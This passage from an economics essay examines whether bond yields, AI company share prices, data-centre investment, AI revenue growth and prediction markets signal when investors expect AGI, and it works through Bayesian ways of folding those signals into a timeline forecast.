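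AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting AGI. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and their bonds compete with the government's for the same lenders. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes an investor who put the companies' capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) expect these financing needs to be large and persistent. MSCI thinks the effect on Treasury yields is limited because investors have begun to demand a larger interest premium on many of the companies' bonds, which makes them a poorer substitute for government debt.

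So a rise in yields could mean that savers expect AGI, that companies want to build data centres, or neither.

### Do rates really follow growth?

Chow and colleagues compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds with later economic growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Countries and years with higher real rates tended to have faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. If one takes their simple regression "far too seriously", as they put it, a 10-year rate of 1.6% in the United States predicted growth of 2.6% a year, and a rate of −0.2% in Britain predicted 0.7%. Each extra percentage point on the real rate went with about one extra point of predicted growth.

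The evidence is weaker than the number of points on the charts suggests. The periods overlap, growth in the four countries moves together, and both rates and growth have drifted down for decades, so many of the points may just repeat the same trend. Investment could also explain why high rates come before fast growth. When there are many good projects to invest in, demand for loans pushes rates up and the projects later raise growth, whatever savers believed.

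Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used better data to test whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. They compared changes in professional growth forecasts with changes in real rates, used shocks to patenting as a source of news about growth, and built real rates for 89 countries from surveys of expected inflation. All three approaches suggested a positive relationship. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version still finds a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth, whereas earlier research, which often used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative one.

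I find the link convincing for ordinary growth, such as the difference between 1% and 4%. None of these countries has had anything like 30% growth, so for AGI the argument rests on theory. The evidence for the part about extinction is weaker still, because Chow and colleagues searched the literature and found essentially no studies of how existential risk affects real rates.

### Yields around the release of new models

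The level of a yield reflects everything that affects saving and borrowing, but its movement around AI news should depend more on AI. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi therefore look at the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track US government bonds for 30 trading days before and after each date.

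On average, yields fell. At some maturities they fell by more than 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. Most of the drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and counted how often the changes around them were as extreme as those around the real dates. A second test kept the real dates but shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table shows the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The windows are 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

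| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which the forecast AGI date was earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which the forecast AGI date was later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The lower two rows split the releases by whether Metaculus's median AGI date, under a definition that includes robotics, moved earlier or later around the release. Yields fell clearly only around the releases that moved the date earlier. In the shorter window, the rank correlation between the change in the Metaculus date and the change in the 20-year yield was 0.59. In the longer window it was 0.17, which could easily be chance.

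The result is fairly robust for such a small sample. It stays about the same when any one release date is left out, including 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and the fall remained statistically significant at longer maturities. But leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes the result insignificant.

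I would worry more about how close together the releases were. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so with the longer window, the average trading day that year fell within three or four release windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the releases' effects, but this works well only if those effects are similar and add up. Because so few days outside the windows are left for comparison, the shorter window provides better evidence.

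### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, long-term rates could have fallen because investors came to expect slower growth, saw less chance of payments becoming worthless, or became less sure about growth. Greater uncertainty about growth should lower distant rates more than nearer ones, but they found no sign of that. If slower expected growth explains the whole fall, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. If a smaller chance of worthless payments explains the whole fall, the average release lowered that annual chance by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total.

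The 2.93 figure is hard to believe. A yearly probability can't fall by 2.93 percentage points unless it starts at 2.93% or higher, or news between releases keeps pushing it back up. The model applies this probability only after the tenth year, so in late 2022 it would have been adding about 2 points to a 30-year real yield of 1.6%. Without those 2 points the yield would have been negative, which means that investors who neither feared extinction nor expected unlimited riches would have been willing to lend to the US government for 30 years at a loss after inflation.

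Andrews and Farboodi have separate evidence against this explanation. If money became worthless, ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones would both become worthless, so a change in the probability of that happening shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change at longer maturities, so something else must have contributed.

They were more willing to draw a conclusion in 2025. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), already proposed measuring investors' beliefs this way. The abstract that circulated that September covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and read the fall as lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* likewise suggested that investors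 might not expect AI to raise living standards broadly. (It also refers to "falling bond prices", but when yields fall, bond prices rise.)

The 2026 version adds another year of releases, adopts the regression for overlapping windows and discusses explanations other economists had proposed in the meantime. It now concludes that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, whatever effects they expect it to have. The total change in the yearly chance of extreme outcomes is still about 3 percentage points, but it is spread over more releases, so the average change per release is smaller.

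One newer explanation is that AI moves wealth between people. In a model by Caleb Maresca, the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer, so they save more even though the economy is booming. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), also by Maresca, assumes that people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, and finds that one-year rates would rise to between 10% and 16%. A forecaster has to choose between models like these before using bond yields to estimate when AGI will arrive.

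Chow and colleagues thought inequality would only dampen the rise in rates. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect the average investor weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on them. In Maresca's later model, by contrast, the rich hold shares while other people set the price of bonds. The disagreement is therefore about who buys long-term government debt, which economists can study.

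Wealthy people's saving could also lower rates without making anyone poorer. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go mostly to households that save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. These households compete to lend their extra savings, which drives rates down.

In April 2026, the economist Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, argued in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with incomes while much of federal spending barely changes. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 70 basis points, even after allowing for growth pushing real rates up. Near the end of the post, they give 101 basis points for the same case.

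They measure an average fall of 9 basis points in the 10-year yield over 15 days around an AI model's release. They estimate that about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth would explain that fall. Andrews and Farboodi's model gives 0.049 points *less* growth for a similar fall, so economists can't yet tell from bond yields whether new AI models make investors expect faster or slower growth. Both changes are tiny compared with the growth transformative AI is supposed to bring.

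Further market evidence gives the safer-debt explanation little support. If the explanation is right, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases that brought the AGI date closer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. The gap between corporate and government yields should also widen on good AI news, since only the government's debt becomes safer in this way. It did not widen around those releases, though AI may have made some corporate borrowers safer at the same time.

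### Open and closed models

Nearly all of these results come from closed models, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It covers 24 closed and 23 open releases. Compared with the general trend, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower after closed releases and 11 to 15 basis points higher after open ones. Pooling all 47 releases gives an effect close to zero.

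Forecasts of the AGI date moved by similar amounts after both types of release, so changes in expected timing alone would not easily explain this contrast in yields. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit. Open models let many more companies build their own AI products, and those companies may need to borrow, which would push rates up. The two sets of dates may also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

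He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which was the main distinction in Andrews and Farboodi's results. The two papers use different lists of models, and mixing open and closed releases could hide the pattern. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish open models, yields still fell around releases that moved the date earlier, but the result was less significant.

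Oddly, yields fell around releases when the Metaculus AGI date moved earlier but did not rise when it moved later. Andrews and Farboodi think the releases where the date moved later weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the releases where the AGI date moved earlier, and by 0.5 points around the others. Most of those changes happened in 2022 and 2023, after which the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

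### Can investors profit from being right?

Suppose an investor is sure that AGI will arrive in 2032 and that money will be worthless afterwards. A contract that pays her a million dollars the day after AGI arrives is no use to her. She could bet that 30-year yields will rise before then, but even if she is right about AGI, she loses the bet if other investors never come to agree with her. They also have to agree early enough for her to spend the winnings.

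This undermines the usual reason for trusting market prices, which is that anyone who knows better can make money by correcting them. The investor could spend her savings instead of lending them, but one person's spending is tiny compared with the world's savings. On this view, long-term rates would respond to AGI only once millions of ordinary savers expected it, so they reflect what savers in general believe more than what the best-informed traders forecast.

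Chow and colleagues' essay proposes borrowing as a partial answer. Someone who borrows \$100 for 30 years at a real rate of 2.6% will owe about \$216 in today's money. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless by then, her expected repayment is only \$108, and she can spend the \$100 immediately, without waiting for anyone to agree with her. They suggest that philanthropists could use such loans to fund AI safety work. But few people can borrow at the government's rate, and lenders limit the size of loans, so I doubt that this would affect the market much.

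Halperin also argues that a bet on rising rates can pay off in time. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose AI-focused hedge fund reportedly managed \$1.5 billion and had made a 47% return. Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise once bond traders take AI seriously. The fund's success shows that investors can profit from early views about AI, though not necessarily by betting on bonds.

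Halperin concedes that markets can misprice long-term bets. He compares them to election betting, where absurd candidates can keep inflated odds for years because nobody wants to tie up money for that long to bet against them. But he also says investors have practice in thinking far ahead, because much of the value of shares comes from profits at least 10 or 20 years away. In March 2026, Silicon Valley's growth expectations still didn't appear to be showing up in interest rates, and Halperin discusses why in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

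I think the objection succeeds against the strongest version of the argument. Investors can profit from AGI if money keeps its value afterwards, but in that case there is much less reason for yields to rise. A forecaster can still learn from yields what savers expect, but has less reason to assume that savers know something about AI that AI researchers don't.

### How closely can yields pin down a date?

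The real yield was about 2.6% in autumn 2025. Suppose it would have been between 0.5% and 2.5% without AGI, which is not a very wide range, since the actual yield rose from below zero to 1.6% during 2022 alone. The formula then gives a 3% to 46% chance that payments become worthless within 30 years. If AGI had only a 50% chance of making them worthless, the upper figure would correspond to a 92% chance of AGI by the mid-2050s. The level of yields is therefore compatible with almost any forecast for the next 30 years, unless investors both expect AGI very soon and are nearly certain that it will make money worthless.

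Changes in yields avoid the problem of the unknown starting point, and they could in principle show when investors expect AGI. If investors became convinced that AGI would arrive around 2040 and make money worthless, yields on bonds maturing before then would hardly change, while yields on later bonds would rise. Around the model releases, ordinary Treasury yields instead fell by similar amounts at most maturities, and beyond ten years the rates that investors implicitly charged for each future year all fell by roughly the same amount. This pattern does not show when investors expect AGI, or whether they expect it at all.

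## What do share prices, investment, revenue and prediction markets say?

Bond yields mostly reflect what savers in general expect. Other signals come from people who follow AI more closely: investors who buy AI companies' shares, managers who build data centres, customers who pay for AI, and forecasters who predict or bet on AGI. In late 2026 most of these signals point to very fast growth in the AI business, which is compatible with both AGI in 2029 and no AGI for decades.

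### Share prices

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), which describes Anthropic as the first publicly traded frontier AI company. In an appendix to their essay on interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought it "simply futile" to look for AGI expectations in share prices, partly because the company that builds AGI might be private. Anthropic's listing weakens that objection, although OpenAI is still private.

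Their other objections still stand. If AI kills everyone, shares are worthless, so investors who fear this won't pay more for AI companies. If AI is safe, a government might take over the company that builds it, or the company might have promised to give its windfall away. Faster growth would raise future profits, but also the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

A simple model shows how the discount rate can outweigh the profits. Suppose the dividends of the whole stock market grow at the same rate $g$ as the economy. The market's price divided by next year's dividend is then $1/(r-g)$, and substituting the Ramsey rule from the previous section, $r = \rho + \gamma g$, gives

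$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\gamma - 1)g}.$$

With $\rho = 1\%$ and $\gamma = 2$, shares cost 33 times dividends when growth is 2%, but only about 3 times dividends when growth is 30%. News of explosive growth would therefore cut the market's value by 90%. With $\gamma = 1$, the ratio is 100 at any growth rate, and with $\gamma$ below 1, faster growth raises it. Chow and colleagues make the same point using the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is $1/\gamma$ here, but they state the condition backwards. Faster growth lowers share prices when this elasticity is below one, not above it.

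Comparing AI companies with the rest of the market avoids much of this problem, since a higher discount rate hurts both. Matthew Barnett, who had proposed using semiconductor shares, made this argument in reply to the appendix. He noted that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year. Shares would rise like this if investors expected AGI soon and expected AI companies and their suppliers to keep the profits, but also if demand for ordinary AI products were strong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) adds other reasons for a high price, including valuable options to expand later and buyers who simply hope to resell at a profit.

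A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Chow and colleagues' appendix pointed out that nobody knows what AI shares would cost if investors gave AGI no chance. Anthropic is an example of how much this matters. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts today's world GDP at $118 trillion. Suppose AGI arrives in six years and Anthropic then makes an annual profit equal to 2% of that figure. At 20 times profits, the company would be worth $47 trillion then, or about $20 trillion today after discounting at 15% a year.

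If Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion without AGI, a price of $2 trillion implies about a 5% chance that AGI arrives and Anthropic captures the profits. The implied chance falls to 0.5% if the company would be worth $1.9 trillion without AGI, and rises to 7.5% if it would be worth $0.5 trillion. Even if everyone agreed on 5%, that could mean a 50% chance of AGI and a 10% chance that Anthropic then captures the profits, or a 10% chance of AGI and a 50% chance that Anthropic captures them.

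Share prices also move a lot for reasons unrelated to AGI. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. A cut of that size would halve the implied chance of AGI in the example above. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in the first session after its third-quarter results. Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled, but it was spending more cash than it brought in.

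Share prices may still contain better information about AI than bond yields do. Another LessWrong commenter argued that professional traders earn money by pricing shares correctly relative to each other, but no client pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

### Investment

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Over the first nine months, they invested $497 billion of the $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, the share was less than two thirds.

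Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to work out what managers must believe to spend this much. They add Oracle to the four companies and estimate total investment of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself.

AI equipment lasts about four years in their model, so companies replace a quarter of it each year. The $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 would therefore have maintained a stock worth $620 billion. If the AI sector becomes $x$ times as productive, companies want $x$ times as much equipment. Over four years they pay for one year of replacing the old stock, for the expansion, and for three years of replacing the larger stock:

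$$2452 = 620\,\bigl[0.25 + (x-1) + 0.75x\bigr], \qquad x \approx 2.7.$$

So the companies are investing as though the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive. In the model, this increase adds only about 5% to US GDP by 2030, because the AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy.

Wachter and Wachter's abstract gives a much wider range, from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth. The higher figures require one or two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. The investment data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% for the later ones because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

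That jump is far short of AGI. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers who produce $52 trillion a year. To reach that, the AI sector would have to grow another 22-fold after the first jump, which would take about three more jumps. Managers who expected nothing like this would still have good reason to spend as much as they do now. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reaches a similar conclusion from simpler arithmetic. He estimates that the data centres need to bring in about $600 billion a year, and thinks a couple more years of current trends could achieve that without superintelligence.

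In the model, companies would want 78% more equipment if managers saw a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump within a year. Without construction delays, they would spend about $1.7 trillion in 2028, compared with about $0.4 trillion just to replace worn-out equipment. Spending that kept accelerating well beyond the 2027 estimate would therefore be better evidence that managers expect a breakthrough than the spending so far.

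The 2.7 figure is rough. If half the 2022 spending went on things like warehouses and stayed at that level, the same formula gives 4.4. Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre in the late 1990s. If the winner takes most of the market, each company may also invest as if it will win, so together they spend more than any shared forecast would justify. The spending also reflects few people's judgement. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that all the growth in US public companies' capital spending in 2025 came from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

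For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices instead. The S&P 500's dividend yield is about 1%, and they assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. Attributing all this growth to AI gives a 4% annual chance of another jump. If two of the seven percentage points came from ordinary growth, the chance would be 3%. When they later let the required return respond to growth, the ratio of share prices to consumption stays at 49.5 however likely a jump is, so share prices provide no information about the chance of one.

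High investment seems to be only weak evidence that AGI is near, while very low investment would probably be strong evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. She thinks high investment would be 95% likely if AGI were that close, and 60% likely if it weren't. High investment should then raise her estimate to 28%, whereas low investment would have cut it to 3%.

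The strong half of this claim depends on managers recognising that AGI is close and on AGI requiring huge data centres. Managers can be slow to react. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the five companies' total investment was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023 before rising fivefold in three years. If the chance of low investment shortly before AGI were 20% instead of 5%, seeing it would cut the forecaster's probability only to 11%.

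High investment also helps cause progress, so it can matter more than its value as a signal suggests. More chips allow more experiments and larger models, regardless of why they were bought. But the AI Futures model already includes growth in computing power, so a forecaster who starts from that model and then moves their AGI forecast earlier because of data-centre spending counts some of the evidence twice.

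### Revenue

The end-of-2031 date in AI Futures Project's revenue extrapolation depends on how long revenue takes to reach a threshold of \$100 trillion:

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{threshold}/\text{current revenue})}{\ln(\text{annual growth factor})},$$

which is $\ln 5000/\ln 4.1 \approx 6.0$ years for \$20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year.

Revenue has since grown faster than this. Anthropic's was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI's nearly tripled to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Their combined revenue is equivalent to about $108 billion a year and has grown 5.6-fold, well above the fourfold growth that Kokotajlo said he would treat as evidence for earlier AGI. If growth continued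 at that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2030, about a year and a half earlier than in the original calculation.

The table starts from the same $108 billion and changes only the growth rate.

| Annual growth | Source of the rate | Revenue reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3-fold | Anthropic, past year | Spring 2029 |
| 5.6-fold | Both companies, past year | Mid-2030 |
| 4.7-fold | Both companies, latest quarter continued for a year | Early 2031 |
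| 4.1-fold | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Mid-2031 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI, past year | Late 2032 |
| 2-fold | Kokotajlo's threshold for later AGI | Mid-2036 |
| 1.5-fold | Illustration | 2043 |

One quarter of new data can shift a revenue extrapolation by years. In July 2026, Wiblin pointed out that if Anthropic's recent growth were naively extrapolated, its revenue would match the size of the world economy in early 2028. Its quarterly growth then slowed from 144% to 47%, and the same calculation now gives mid-2031.

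Even these dates hold only if growth never slows, and AI Futures Project admits that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Suppose that revenue grows 5.6-fold over the next year, and that the logarithm of the annual growth factor then shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If it shrinks by 20% a year, revenue reaches $100 trillion in late 2033. If it shrinks by 25%, revenue gets there in 2043, and if it shrinks by 30%, revenue levels off at about $34 trillion. A few quarters of data aren't enough to tell which rate is right. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

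The choice of threshold matters less. If revenue grows 5.6-fold a year, using $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion brings the date forward by only 16 months. But neither threshold marks the arrival of AGI. If AGI arrived in mid-2028, after two more years of growth at this rate, AI revenue would be about $3.4 trillion, or 3% of world GDP, and businesses would still need time to adopt AGI. AI that people have to supervise could also bring in trillions of dollars.

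The revenue figures also have problems. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so adding the two companies' figures mixes different measures. Comparing revenue with GDP is also misleading, because GDP leaves out what companies pay their suppliers, and AI companies pass much of their revenue on to data centre owners. Mint reports that Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers who used its models' answers to train their own models.

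### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market. Its users submit probabilities or whole distributions, and the site combines them and scores each user's accuracy once the answer is known. Users risk their reputation but no money, so anyone can forecast AGI in 2050 for free, but they also lose very little if they forget to update the forecast. In a real-money prediction market, people buy contracts that pay, say, \$1 if AGI arrives by a given date, and the price serves as a probability. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can bet more. Manifold is a market that uses play money. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030.

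Metaculus's forecast date for AGI depends on how the question defines it. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker question requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and on school-leaving maths, and learn an old Atari game. The stronger question requires a system that can pass a longer and harder Turing test, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car using a robot.

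Neither question matches the definition of AGI as AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. A system could meet the weaker question's criteria and still be unable to do most office jobs. The stronger question requires building the car, so a system might fail it even if it could do every office job. The questions are also easy to confuse. Wachter and Wachter report that the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2028 as of March 2026. They cite the stronger question's ID number, but the date is much closer to the weaker question's median.

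Betting real money gives people a reason to be careful, but when the date is distant it also gives them a reason not to bet. Suppose a contract costs 15 cents and pays \$1 in six years if AGI has arrived by then. Someone certain that AGI won't arrive can take the other side for 85 cents and collect \$1 at the end, a return of 2.7% a year. If safe bonds pay 4%, she would earn more from bonds, so the contract can stay at 15 cents even if everyone thinks it is worthless.

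More generally, let $q$ be the price, $r$ the interest rate and $T$ the number of years until the contract pays. A trader who cares only about expected profit has no reason to bet on either side if her probability $p$ satisfies

$$1-(1-q)(1+r)^T \;<\; p \;<\; q(1+r)^T.$$

With a 4% interest rate, a six-year contract priced at 50 cents is compatible with any belief between 37% and 63%, and one priced at 20 cents with any belief between 0% and 25%. For a one-year contract at 50 cents, the range is only 48% to 52%. Contracts that end within about a year are therefore much more informative, though they cover only the earliest part of the distribution of possible arrival dates. An exchange can narrow these ranges by paying interest on the money it holds.

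Lock-up also leads to thin trading, because few people want to tie up money for years. In a small market, one enthusiast can move the price and nobody gains much by correcting it. If a trader can buy only 10,000 contracts at a price that is 5 cents too low, her expected profit is \$500, too little to justify a serious study of AI timelines.

If AGI makes money less valuable, as the interest-rate argument assumes, prediction-market prices will understate the probability of AGI. A trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and that a dollar would then be worth half as much to her, should pay only 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, even if she ignores interest.

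Loose definitions tend to raise the price of contracts on unlikely events. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by the deadline. The judges will recognise it 80% of the time if it arrives, but they will also declare it 10% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because a company has announced it. The chance that the contract pays is then $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 13.5\%$, mostly because of false alarms. A well-informed trader should therefore pay 13.5 cents for a contract that pays one dollar, even though she thinks AGI is only 5% likely.

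The table compares the signals, with AGI dates earlier or later than a forecaster would otherwise have given.

| Signal | Direction in late 2026 | Horizon | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Slightly earlier, if AI companies keep the profits | All future years, with no way to separate them | Unknown value of AI companies without AGI |
| Investment | Slightly earlier | About four years, the life of AI equipment | Demand for ordinary AI products |
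| Revenue | Earlier than in December 2025 | A year or two before the growth rate becomes guesswork | Slowing growth |
| Metaculus | Medians of 2028 and 2032, so earlier or later depending on the forecaster | Every future year | Definitions that don't match AGI |
| Real-money contracts | Depends on the price, which can be far too high for unlikely events | About a year | Locked-up money and loose definitions |

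## How can a market signal be turned into a change in the distribution?

A forecaster can take markets into account in at least three ways. They can count the market as one more expert and give its forecast a weight, treat a price as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, or flatten their whole distribution because market prices seem inconsistent with it. The choice matters because when bond yields look too low for AGI to be near, weighting and Bayes' rule lower the chance of AGI in the next two years, while flattening raises it.

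### Three procedures compared

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving within 2 years, 45% in years 3 to 10, 25% in years 11 to 30 and 15% later. She then notices that bond yields are lower than she would expect if investors thought AGI was close. The table shows what each procedure needs and how it changes her forecast. All inputs in this example are illustrative.

| Procedure | Inputs | Within 2 years | Years 3 to 10 | Years 11 to 30 | Later |
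|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Count the market as an expert | The market's whole distribution (2%, 8%, 30%, 60%) and a weight (20%) | 12% | 38% | 26% | 24% |
| Apply Bayes' rule | The chance of such low yields for each arrival date, and the chance that investors are informed (30%) | 13% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Flatten | How far to move each period towards an equal share of 25% (30% of the way) | 18% | 39% | 25% | 18% |

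A forecaster can count the market as an expert in the linear pool described earlier. This suits Metaculus, which publishes a distribution. A bond yield is a single number consistent with almost any forecast for the next 30 years, so the forecaster would have to make up most of the bond market's distribution.

Bayes' rule needs more inputs, but people can argue about each one separately. Someone who knows about bonds can say how surprising today's yield would be if AGI were two years away, even if they have no opinion about when AGI will arrive.

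### What exactly is the signal?

Long-term real interest rates have risen, although people often describe the signal as the absence of a rise. The 30-year US real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, when Basil Halperin checked it for his Mercatus Center interview, and 3.19% on 23 November, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February came from real yields rather than higher expected inflation.

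Real rates still haven't risen as far as they should have if investors expected AGI soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used a simple growth model to calculate how large the rise should be. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would add 13 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, and a 50% chance within ten years would add 6.5. For a date 20 years away, a 45% chance would add about 3 points, a 20% chance 1.1 and a 10% chance 0.5.

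The yield has risen 1.6 points since the end of 2022. If AI caused all of that rise, the model would imply roughly a one in four chance of transformative AI within 20 years. But the model predicts a real rate of 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI. The yield is only 0.4 points above that baseline, which implies a chance below 10%.

The cause of the rise matters as much as the baseline. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links higher real borrowing costs across major economies to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth (*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, The News International, 2026). A fifth of the whole increase since 2022 would be about 0.3 points, which again implies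 a chance below 10%.

A usable signal needs a number and a baseline. In the worked example, the signal is a 30-year real yield less than 3 percentage points above its level at the end of 2022, which means below 4.6%.

### Applying Bayes' rule

Investors count as informed here if they have a good idea of when AGI will arrive and this knowledge affects bond yields in the way Chow and colleagues expect. If investors are informed, a yield below 4.6% would be very surprising with AGI less than two years away and unsurprising with AGI more than 30 years away, so the forecaster puts the chance of such a yield at 5%, 20%, 60% and 90% for her four periods. If investors aren't informed, yields depend on things like government deficits, so she puts the chance at 70% for all four periods.

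Let $p_i$ be her original probability for period $i$, $\ell_i$ the chance of the signal if investors are informed, and $k$ the chance that they are. Then

$$L_i = k\,\ell_i + (1-k)\times 0.7, \qquad p_i' = \frac{p_i L_i}{\sum_j p_j L_j}.$$

With $k = 0.3$, the likelihood for the first two years is $0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.505$. The likelihoods for the later periods are 0.55, 0.67 and 0.76. Multiplying all four likelihoods by the original probabilities of their periods and adding the results gives 0.605, so the new chance of AGI within two years is $0.15 \times 0.505/0.605 \approx 12.5\%$.

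| Trust in investors ($k$) | Within 2 years | Years 3 to 10 | Years 11 to 30 | Later | Median (years) | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 8.2 | 0% |
| 30% | 13% | 41% | 28% | 19% | 9.3 | 19% |
| 60% | 9% | 35% | 31% | 24% | 13.5 | 45% |
| 90% | 4% | 27% | 37% | 32% | 20.1 | 83% |
| 100% | 2% | 24% | 39% | 35% | 22.5 | 100% |

(The medians assume that the probability is spread evenly within each period.)

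The last column shows that the forecaster also comes to think investors know less than she had assumed. Her original forecast implied that informed investors would probably have pushed the yield above 4.6%. They didn't, so she revises both her timeline for AGI, which gets longer, and her opinion of investors. Someone who was nearly certain of early AGI would mostly revise their opinion of investors.

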